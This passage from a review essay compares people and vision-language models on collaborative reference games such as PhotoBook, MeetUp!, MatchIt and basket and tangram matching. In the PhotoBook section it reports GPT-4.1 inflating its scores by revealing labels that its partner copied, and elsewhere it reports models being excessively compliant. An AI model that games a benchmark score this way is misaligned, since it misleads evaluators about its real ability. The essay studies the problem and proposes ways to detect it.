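*An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding* (2019), which builds on the dataset, reports 5,191 successes among its 6,760 conversations. In the other 23%, the players chose different dots, although the instructions told them to be very sure before choosing and the software blocked any choice in the first minute. Some of these players may have guessed as their six minutes ran out, but others probably believed they had agreed.

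Udagawa and Aizawa wanted a task that was easy to score, so they had programs read a finished conversation along with one player's view and predict which dot that player chose. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time. A program that saw only the dots reached 32%, because people prefer dots that stand out, especially dark ones. Adding the conversation raised this to 43%. On a slightly different sample of the same test, two human annotators averaged 82.5%.

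### Photographs that come back

In PhotoBook, Haber and colleagues used photographs from COCO, as VisDial and GuessWhat?! did. They made the task harder by choosing similar photographs for each game, which might all show a person and a cat. Each player sees a page of six photographs, three of them highlighted, and labels each highlighted one as common (the partner has it too) or different. After both players submit their labels, a new page appears that repeats some of the earlier photographs. A game has five pages, and the two players give 30 labels in total.

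The players labelled 28.62 of the 30 correctly on average, compared with 15 expected from random guessing. They got faster, taking almost three minutes on the first page and about half that on the fifth.

Their descriptions also became shorter. In a sample of ten games, Haber and colleagues compared the first and last descriptions of six photographs. The average length fell from 10.0 words to 5.7, but the number of content words (mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives) hardly changed, from 5.2 to 5.1. Players mostly dropped words like "a" and "with". In one game, a player first asked about a boy in a teal and yellow shirt holding a bear in a red shirt, and by the third mention this had become "Teal shirt boy?" Haber and colleagues interpret this shortening as pairs forming conceptual pacts, like those in Brennan and Clark's card games. Use of "the" rose by 13% between the first and last pages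 even though players used fewer words overall, which fits the move from "a" to "the" in the tangram experiment.

Haber and colleagues report that descriptions alternate with clarification questions, acceptances, rejections and acknowledgements. They didn't count these, so the claim that the dialogue is more varied than VisDial's is based on reading examples.

They also built a simple program that reads a stretch of conversation and picks out which of the displayed photographs the players are discussing. To test whether the earlier conversation helps, they gave one version what the players had said about each photograph on earlier pages.

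| What the program receives | F-score for the photographs under discussion |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 23.5 |
| Current talk and photographs | 64.9 |
| Current talk, photographs and earlier mentions | 65.4 |
| Current talk and earlier mentions, no photographs | 45.6 |

Access to the earlier mentions adds only about half a point, even though the dataset was built to study shared history. This is partly because 41% of the test items are first mentions, which have no history. Many shortened descriptions are also easy to understand without it. A reader can match "the carrot lady" to a photograph of a woman holding a plastic carrot without knowing how the name arose. The history matters more for names like "strange", which one pair used for a photograph they had first described as a strange bike with two visible wheels in the back. The program with access to the earlier mentions found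 that photograph, and the version without them didn't. Both versions did worse on later mentions than on first ones, so this program made little use of the pacts that people had formed.

### Meeting in the right room

In MeetUp!, players move between rooms to find each other as well as describe pictures. Ilinykh and colleagues gave each game ten connected rooms. Players see only their current room and move with commands such as "north" that are hidden from the partner. The software tells both players to meet in a particular type of room, such as a kitchen. Four rooms are of that type, and both players start somewhere else. Each types "done" to signal that they have met.

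Because there are four matching rooms, recognising a kitchen isn't enough. Players who each stopped in a random kitchen would be in the same one a quarter of the time, but the actual players met in 87% of the 430 completed games. In another 10% they were in different rooms of the right type, and in 3% at least one was in the wrong type of room. Most failures therefore happened because both players wrongly accepted that they were in the same room.

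Players asked very few questions. Ilinykh and colleagues counted 615 messages that ended in a question mark, or 1.43 per game, compared with ten questions in a complete VisDial conversation and about five in a GuessWhat?! game. The count is rough, since people typing quickly often leave out question marks, but it fits the rest of the players' messages, which were mostly reports. Players opened by saying where they were, listed objects they could see, announced plans ("i'll try to find it") and, before typing "done", usually confirmed that they had met. They moved about twice for each message and passed through many rooms without sending one.

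Even under equal rules, one player usually talked more. Ilinykh and Dobnik (2023) observe in *The VDG Challenge* that experienced players tended to ask their partner to stay in one room and describe it while they themselves searched. These pairs had chosen the roles of describer and searcher themselves and, unlike the players in GuessWhat?!, could drop them whenever the plan stopped working.

| Game | Conversations | Average length | Result |
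|---|---|---|---|
| MutualFriends | 11,157 | 11.4 messages | 81% completed |
| OneCommon | 6,760 | 4.8 turns | 77% chose the same dot |
| PhotoBook | 2,506 | about 66 messages | 95% of labels correct |
| MeetUp! | 430 | 13.2 turns | 87% met in the right type of room |

### Models playing PhotoBook

People mostly succeed in these games by understanding each other. A vision-language model might succeed in some other way, and Imai, İnan and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025). They had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each play 50 games of PhotoBook with a copy of itself. To keep the games short, they gave each player three pictures and stopped after three rounds. A pair could earn up to 18 points, and guessing would earn about 9.

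| Pair | Points out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52 |

GPT-4.1 scored within two points of people but communicated differently. People exchanged many short messages and could correct each other after every few words. The models sent long descriptions of their pictures and left their partner to work out which pictures matched. People's scores rose from round to round, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell. People were also the quickest to stop introducing new words for pictures they had already discussed.

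Imai and colleagues used a program that compares text with images to measure how closely each description matched its picture. In later rounds, people switched to shorthand and their descriptions matched less closely, but they kept scoring well. Across all players, a closer match did not predict a higher score. A benchmark that rewarded close matches would therefore penalise people for using the common ground they had built.

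The most important result is that the models often announced their labels during the conversation, and their partners tended to copy them. If both players have the same correct labels, a partner who copies gets full marks without comparing any pictures. If one player's correct labels are common, different, common and the partner's are different, common, common, copying gets only one of the three right. Three pictures allow only eight combinations of labels, and the two players had the same correct labels in 56 of 150 rounds (37%).

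Imai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher, out of 6 per round, in these rounds, where the correct labels coincided, than in the rest. People's scores differed by less than a tenth of a point. GPT-4.1's gap fell to 0.26 when the researchers gave it new instructions that included a warning not to reveal its guesses.

Imai and colleagues describe this as score inflation, which is right for the rounds where the labels matched. GPT-4.1's average of 15.0 is not necessarily too high by a similar amount, because copying loses points in the other 63% of rounds. The gap does show that part of GPT-4.1's score depended on its partner's labels when it should have depended only on the pictures. The new instructions also told the model to describe what it saw and ask short, precise questions, so the warning may not account for all of the improvement.

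These three models are well behind today's, so their scores are out of date, but the method still works for any model that plays PhotoBook. It splits the rounds by whether copying would help, and it requires no judgement about the quality of the conversation.

### Equal players, scripted talk

*Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues, 2024) turns several picture games into tests for large models. In one of them, MatchIt, two models work out whether they have the same picture. Both have the same job, and they win only if both give the right answer. A program called the game master prompts each model to describe its picture and ask a question, passes the messages on, and then prompts each to answer the other's question.

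In MatchIt, the commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won 78–87% of the games they finished. InternVL2-26B, an open model, did best with 93%. But in the study's reference game, in which one model describes one of three pictures and another has to find it, InternVL2-26B won only 34% of finished games, no better than choosing at random. Winning MatchIt therefore doesn't require the ability to describe a picture so that a partner can tell it from similar ones.

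Some of the MatchIt scores also reflect the mix of pictures. A third of the photograph pairs were identical, a third similar and a third completely different, so two models that always answered "different" would win two thirds of the games. Hakimov and colleagues had expected the completely different pairs to be easiest, but models did best on identical ones. They take this as a sign that the models compared the pictures less than the game was meant to require. In the reference game, the strongest models often won by writing a description so detailed that it would have identified the picture in almost any set.

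Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that the game master determines much of the strategy in MatchIt. A model never has to decide whether to ask, when to ask or when it knows enough, because the script fixes all three. The game is therefore still a series of questions and answers, although both players now ask and answer. Hakimov and colleagues also adapted the rooms from MeetUp! into a game in which a single player explores them and has no partner to find. Both games belong to the clembench collection of games, whose site still lists them in its multimodal set.

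More recent games let the models organise the conversation. In one task from PARLEY, two models see versions of the same scene, each with two objects missing, and must find all four differences. Each model can look at its own scene and report a missing object whenever it chooses. Hernandez and Wilson found that pairs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 80 of 100 games. They put the human range at roughly 70–85%, but it comes from experiments with different formats, so it's only a rough guide.

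Even successful conversations contained many errors. Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list every error in 400 conversations from PARLEY's four tasks, including the successful ones. It found 1,621, about four per conversation, including failures to check that the partner had understood and repeated attempts at something that had already failed. They also report that the models were excessively compliant, whereas people usually err by assuming that others see what they see. The compliance matches the copying in PhotoBook, though a model's list of another model's errors is weaker evidence than Imai and colleagues' comparison of scores. When Hernandez and Wilson added an instruction for each type of failure, average success over the four tasks rose from 60.5% to 70.5%.

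*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) comes closer to Schlangen's definition, because the players must agree on every move. Two models receive maps of the same maze, drawn in text characters, with different squares hidden. The game ends if they step into a wall. Hernandez and Wilson report that models that could do well alone did much worse in pairs. Two models can agree on a move without either having told the other about a wall.

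### The price of free conversation

The datasets in which people talk most freely are small. MeetUp! has 430 conversations, compared with about 123,000 in VisDial and 155,280 in GuessWhat?!. Ilinykh and colleagues planned to collect more, but the public dataset still had 430 when Ilinykh and Dobnik described it in 2023. They proposed using MeetUp! alongside Cups, in which two people look at a table from different sides and work out which cups each of them can't see. Cups has eight conversations, though some last over an hour.

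Equal roles don't fully explain why these datasets are small. He et al. collected 11,157 conversations in 13.5 hours, because MutualFriends needs only a list and a chat window. PhotoBook games took 14 minutes on average. MeetUp! needed two people online together, and the researchers had to discard a fifth of the games because someone left or the software failed. These collections are large compared with the tangram experiment, which had eight pairs, but small for training a neural network from scratch. Current models learn language from other data and need these games mainly for testing, so size is less of a problem than it was in 2019.

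Scoring remains difficult. The outcome of a MeetUp! game is easy to check, but it gives one result for about thirteen turns and doesn't show which turn helped. Ilinykh and Dobnik proposed asking programs to write the next message at chosen points in a recorded conversation. Automatic measures would compare each message with what the person had written, and human judges would rate its relevance, usefulness and correctness. The proposal left out playing the whole game, which they said would need a different kind of challenge. This removes much of the purpose of equal roles, since the program never has to continue the conversation from its own message.

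Other tests also make the model an overhearer. Udagawa and Aizawa, and Haber and colleagues, built programs that read conversations people had already finished. *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue* (2026) gives models finished MeetUp! conversations to test how well they keep track of what two players share. Models did better when they recorded the shared information step by step, as pictures or as text, than when they reasoned over the whole conversation at once. Keeping track of shared information is part of conversational grounding, but an overhearer can't ask what someone meant.

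An overhearer may also be unable to tell whether two people have understood each other. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tested whether models can detect hidden disagreement in collaborative conversations. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, each improved by more than 20 points when given either the participants' private thoughts or their private background along with the transcript. With this information, even the small model beat every model that had only the transcript. Picture games have an advantage here because the researcher knows exactly what each player could see, and so can identify a false agreement that the conversation doesn't reveal.

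### What the equality adds

Equal roles let either player volunteer information, doubt the other or ask for more, and players did all three in the recorded games. PhotoBook also weakens the explanation that VisDial's conversations are uniform because everyday photographs leave nothing to clarify. Its photographs come from the same collection as VisDial's, and showing players similar ones was enough to make them ask for clarification.

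It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the roles themselves, because none of these studies changed the roles while keeping everything else the same. PhotoBook, for example, also gave its players a shared goal, similar pictures and several chances to talk about each one. The Map Task, which has unequal roles, suggested that freedom to speak may matter more than equality. MatchIt also suggests this, since its two models have equal roles but follow a script.

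A good result also doesn't guarantee that the players understood each other. The rule-based program in MutualFriends won as often as a person, but its partners felt ignored, and GPT-4.1 gained points in PhotoBook whenever its partner's labels happened to suit it. Players can also agree with each other and still fail, as when two MeetUp! players agree that they have met while standing in different kitchens. Designers of a benchmark with equal roles can detect some of these cases by including rounds in which going along with the partner gives the wrong answer, and reporting the scores for those rounds separately.

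## Does a model's performance depend on the role it is given?

Most tests put a vision-language model in only one role, so a poor score may reflect the role, the partner or the model itself. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) made these causes easier to separate in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* by testing all four pairings of people and GPT-5.2 as director and matcher.

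Their game closely follows Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's card task, but uses photographs of baskets instead of tangrams, since baskets have no ready names either. The director sees twelve baskets in a set order. The matcher sees the same twelve mixed with six others and has to pick out the director's twelve and put them in that order. They can type whatever they like to each other, so the matcher can ask questions. Each pair plays four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The human players knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which. Eighty-nine pairs finished all four rounds.

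| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round | Words used | Words reused from the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | Fewest, falling by 75 a round | Over half |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change | Most of the four | Few |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | About twice as many as two people | As many as two people at first, then fewer |
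| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | About three times as many as two people | At least 60% |

The last column is the share of content words in a basket's description that the pair had already used for that basket in the previous round. The share can be high even if the descriptions don't get shorter. Two copies of GPT-5.2 reused many words because they kept giving long descriptions, about 37 content words per basket in every round. The matcher often repeated the whole description, where a person would type "done" or "got it". People reused some words and dropped others. One pair considered several descriptions of a basket and settled on "scary rodent" by the third round, with the matcher supplying some of the words.

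Accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 directed a person. A drop of 15 points a round would take a pair from 85% to about 40% by the fourth round. In one of these games, the person could not tell two dark, bucket-shaped baskets apart, but asked several questions about them in the first two rounds and placed the right one both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. In the fourth, it described a basket that the person had already placed. When the person pointed this out, GPT-5.2 replied that the placement was correct.

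The matcher attempted a repair here, and the director failed to act on it. But the original mistake had little to do with language, because the director had lost track of which basket came next. Zeng and colleagues saw GPT-5.2 describe baskets in the wrong order in other games too, and they attribute the fall in accuracy to this and to its changing descriptions. Only the director has to keep its place in a list, so that role may be harder for reasons unrelated to common ground.

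### What do the follow-up games support?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground". They had switched off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly, and they checked the effect in a few extra games between models, running each variant at most twice.

| GPT-5.2 playing with a copy of itself | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
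| No reasoning (main experiment, 18 pairs) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| No reasoning, simpler instructions | 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| High reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

They interpret the reasoning results as showing no common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily. But a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has almost no room to rise, and all three reasoning variants ended about as high as pairs of people, who passed 90% in the fourth round, or higher. None of the three showed the steady fall seen in the main experiment. There are too few games to establish that reasoning prevents the fall, especially when one misplaced basket lowers accuracy by eight points, and the results certainly do not support the claim that reasoning makes no difference.

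The word counts support the conclusion better. With reasoning, the models still used between 1,134 and 1,809 words in the fourth round, about as many as in the first. With high reasoning, however, the descriptions of the twelve baskets shrank from 663 content words to 327, though that was still about 27 per basket.

The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy began at 25% or 33%, depending on which model directed. Two copies of one model probably describe and interpret pictures in similar ways, so some of their success may come from that similarity rather than from anything they worked out together.

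Two features of the set-up may also have lowered the scores. First, the instructions told the models that "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the same twelve baskets appeared in every round and another line correctly said that only their order had changed. Second, the models received the text of earlier rounds without the pictures, on the reasoning that people could no longer see them either. But a person can remember what the "scary rodent" looked like, while the model had only the words, which may not have been enough to identify the basket.

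*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, changed both features. In 40 games of five rounds each, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 played with a copy of itself. Each model received pictures from the earlier rounds, marked to show which placements had been right, and the instructions said that the same baskets would return. Accuracy was now high under every condition. The follow-up did not include games with the old set-up, so we can't tell which change stopped the decline.

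This study did vary the instruction about length. One version asked the models to be "concise but informative", much as in the first study. The other told the director to use one or two words in later rounds. Under the first version, GPT-5.2 used about 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 about 710, and both totals fell only modestly over time. The second version cut these totals by 63% and 76%. GPT-5.5 ended with fewer than three words per basket, such as "rect picnic", and scored 97.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped to 92.5% in its last round, and some of its labels were probably too vague to distinguish similar baskets.

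Zeng and colleagues say the models used short labels because they were instructed to, and distinguish these labels from conceptual pacts, which people form without being told to. They are right that the labels weren't spontaneous. But a label of two or three words can work in the fifth round only if it singles out the basket, and the matcher can use the earlier rounds to interpret it. The first study's claim that GPT-5.2 cannot build common ground at all is therefore too strong. The evidence better supports the claim that these models don't shorten their descriptions unless told to. The two sets of instructions also differed in format and other details, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole difference.

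None of these follow-ups included people, so the evidence for the steepest fall, which occurred when GPT-5.2 directed a person, comes from only 17 pairs, using the original instructions and one model without reasoning.

### When the matcher may only choose

In some reference games, the director writes one message, the matcher picks a picture, and both learn whether the choice was right. These games test whether players adapt to each other over time, but because the matcher cannot ask questions, they don't test whether players can repair a misunderstanding within a turn.

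*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five older models in each role, using recorded games between people. Each game had four similar photographs, each of which was the target six times. GPT-4 did well as the listener, choosing correctly 89% of the time in the first round and 91% in the last. When the photographs appeared only once and kept the same labels throughout, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 100%, the same as people.

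That perfect score may not depend much on the pictures. If a photograph is always labelled "B", a model can learn to match messages about a red bicycle with "B" without looking at the photograph. Hua and Artzi raise this possibility themselves. GPT-4 scored lower when the labels changed every time, which is consistent with this explanation, but those games also showed the model many more images.

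None of the five models behaved as people do when speaking. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, while the two open models mostly repeated their first message. When told to shorten their messages, the three commercial models did, but they kept introducing new words, which forces a listener to work out the description again. They settled on stable short names only when the instructions also told them to reuse words from earlier messages. These models did better as listeners than as speakers, but part of that gap reflects the scoring, which requires listeners only to be right but also requires speakers to become brief.

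In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), players swapped roles after every turn. People and GPT-5 described each of ten tangrams five times, in pairs of two people, two models, or one of each.

| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per message at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
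| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 got almost half of the first round wrong, but they learned from the feedback and beat people by the end. The mixed pairs, in which GPT-5 worked with a person, learned much less. People usually describe a tangram to each other by comparing it to something, such as a leaping dancer, while GPT-5 mostly described triangles and angles. GPT-5 favoured descriptions that had worked over those that had failed when its partner was a copy of itself, but not when its partner was a person.

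In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write short comparisons. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. These pairs were more accurate than mixed pairs with the standard instructions, but still clearly less accurate than two people. Jones and colleagues suggest that forming conventions depends on the pair and not on either player alone, because partners need to see the figures in compatible ways before they can agree on a name. Since the players alternated roles, the difference can't come from one side always directing, which makes it harder to attribute all of the problems in the basket game to the director's role.

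### Training a model to say less

A model that shortens its descriptions only on request might learn through training to do so unprompted. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took 2,000 television scripts and found places where a character mentions something again in fewer words. For each, they trained the model to prefer a continuation of the scene with the shorter mention over one that repeated the long one. They also included first mentions, where the full phrase was the right choice, so that the model would not become terse with a listener who didn't know what it meant. Finally, they taught it to write a special marker before referring back to something.

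The models were tested on a game without pictures that they had never trained on, in which a speaker describes one of four household words without using the word itself. Over six rounds, the trained version of Gemma shortened its messages by 26% and the trained version of Llama by 14%, while listeners became more accurate. People's final messages were still shorter, at 17 characters compared with 31 for Gemma and 42 for Llama.

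The human figure excludes the 35.5% of participants whose wording varied most. Hua and colleagues believe these people misread the instructions and thought they had to keep changing their descriptions. They may be right, but the exclusion makes the human players look more consistent than the full group was. The game also has no pictures, so it doesn't show whether the habit would carry over to baskets or tangrams, where the speaker must also choose which visible feature to keep.

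### From listener to questioner

*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) kept the model as matcher and varied how much it had to find out for itself. The study used pictures of dogs, baskets and tangrams from earlier experiments and 536 descriptions of them from successful human games. GPT-5.4 played the director for every model. In the easiest version, the matcher received a recorded description and chose a picture. In the other versions, it could ask questions about the full description, started from one uninformative detail, or started from nothing and could ask only yes/no questions.

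| Matcher | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One detail, questions allowed | Yes/no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |

The last version makes the matcher much like the GuessWhat?! questioner. All eight models did worse in it than in the first version, although they asked the most questions there. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 31 points and GPT-5.5 only six, so a model's score as a listener is a poor guide to its score as a questioner. Asking many questions is not enough either, since Gemini asked more than GPT-5.5 and still came second.

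People would probably show some of this drop too, because a description carries much more information than a few yes/no answers. Wang and Rambow did not test human players under the same restriction, and their human scores come from the original games, in which people could talk freely. Even the best version of each model scored below those players overall, by about 7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25 for GPT-5.5.

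Being allowed to ask questions helped the matchers a little, but they revised fewer than 2% of their selections. Of 49 revisions, 26 corrected a mistake, 18 replaced one wrong answer with another, and five replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The models also tended to report more confidence than their accuracy justified.

Reasoning again helped more when the model could talk to a partner. On the tangrams, when GPT-5.4 could only choose, it scored 50.6% without reasoning and 52.4% with medium reasoning. When it could also ask questions, reasoning raised its score from 52.4% to 60.7%. This is another reason for caution about the basket experiment, where GPT-5.2 had to hold long conversations with reasoning switched off. The newest models in these studies of roles are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the models tested in *Believing Is Seeing*.

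### Models as overhearers

The early GuessWhat?! guesser was an overhearer, as were the programs given recorded human answers in VisDial's scoring and those that read finished OneCommon and PhotoBook games. Li and colleagues credit Madureira and Schlangen (2024) with the general point that systems trained and tested on transcripts are necessarily overhearers, which limits what they can learn about grounding and clarification.

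Overhearing is a handicap for people as well. Schober and Clark found in 1989 that overhearers matched pictures less accurately than matchers did, because the director adjusted only to the matcher's questions. Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the test with models in *LVLMs Are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025). According to Zeng and colleagues, the models did much worse than Schober and Clark's human overhearers and, unlike them, did not improve over the rounds. People who listen from the start can learn the pair's names for things even though they cannot ask about them.

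Li and colleagues gave the overhearer a harder task, judging whether the two speakers understood each other. They showed open models passages from the Map Task with one expression marked, such as "the parked van", and asked whether the giver and the follower currently took it to mean the same landmark. The correct answer was "yes" for 72% of the 13,077 expressions. The table shows the results for their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which read the conversation from its start through the end of the current stretch of the route.

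| What the model received besides the dialogue | Answered "yes" | Right when the speakers agreed | Right when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% |
| A written account of how the maps differ | 71.6% | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% |

The maps raised overall accuracy from 61.4% to 73.7%, but a program that always said "yes" would have scored 72.1%. The average of the last two columns, which is not raised by that strategy, rose only from 63% to 67%. The maps mostly made the model more likely to say "yes", and it missed more of the cases in which the speakers had not reached the same interpretation. The written account had nearly the same effect, so the effect came from the information rather than the pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark that both people could mean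 as one that both do mean.

The word "overestimate" in Li and colleagues' title needs some care, because with the maps the model said "yes" almost exactly as often as it should have, and its errors were in which cases it chose. This pattern was clearest in this model and varied among the other four, all of them small. The model also did better when it could read past the marked expression, as one would expect if understanding depends on what the hearer does next. In the text-only condition, reading the rest of the current stretch raised their combined measure of performance on both kinds of case from 0.44 to 0.60.

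The answer key comes from *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, which records separately what the speaker meant and what the hearer understood. The original Map Task labels couldn't show this. They gave two parked vans on one map the same label because the names matched, and gave "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs" different labels even when both names marked the same spot. The new labels correct both problems.

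For each expression, the annotator also answers five yes/no questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the speaker only asking whether something exists, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the conversation give any evidence of how the hearer took the expression?
3. Did the hearer take it in without asking for a repeat or an explanation?
4. Did the hearer link it to a particular landmark?
5. Is the hearer imagining a landmark that is missing from their own map?

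The order follows the steps by which a phrase becomes common ground. A hearer who says "I don't have that" has understood the words but has not linked them to anything, so the two speakers do not yet share an interpretation, although neither has misunderstood the other. Li and colleagues count these cases as "no", along with real misunderstandings, which were rare in the annotations. Their test therefore measures, at least in part, the ability to recognise that a hearer hasn't yet settled on a landmark.

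GPT-5 produced the annotations from the transcript and lists of possible landmarks. It could not ask the speakers what they meant either, so the answer key is itself an overhearer's judgement. The researchers estimated how reliable the labels were, but a model that disagrees with the key may sometimes be right. A game that records which landmark each player has in mind would avoid this problem.

### How much vision does matching take?

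In its simplest form, the overhearer's task is to pick a picture based on one recorded message. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested whether this requires a trained vision model. The program had to identify which of twelve tangrams a human director was describing, using the first message the director typed about it. Bingham's program turns the message into a web search, retrieves seven images, and compares their shapes with each tangram using classical image-matching methods instead of a trained vision model. It chose correctly 44.3% of the time. The best of six vision-language models scored 43.0% and the weakest 12.7%, while random choice would give 8.3% and people reach 77–80%.

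The program still depends on pictures. When Bingham gave it images retrieved for a different message, its score fell to 6.1%. It also relies heavily on its search engine to connect a phrase like "ice skater" to a shape, and the six models had no such help. So the result shows that a program can match shapes without a learned representation of images if something else finds the right images first. The comparison is also less precise than the 991 reported trials suggest, because the margins of error are as wide as about 165 trials would produce. The percentages are consistent with that smaller number too.

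The six models match images with text and cannot hold a conversation, so they are a poor guide to current vision-language models. In Wang and Rambow's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within six points of people on tangrams from the same collection of recorded games, though it had fuller descriptions to work from.
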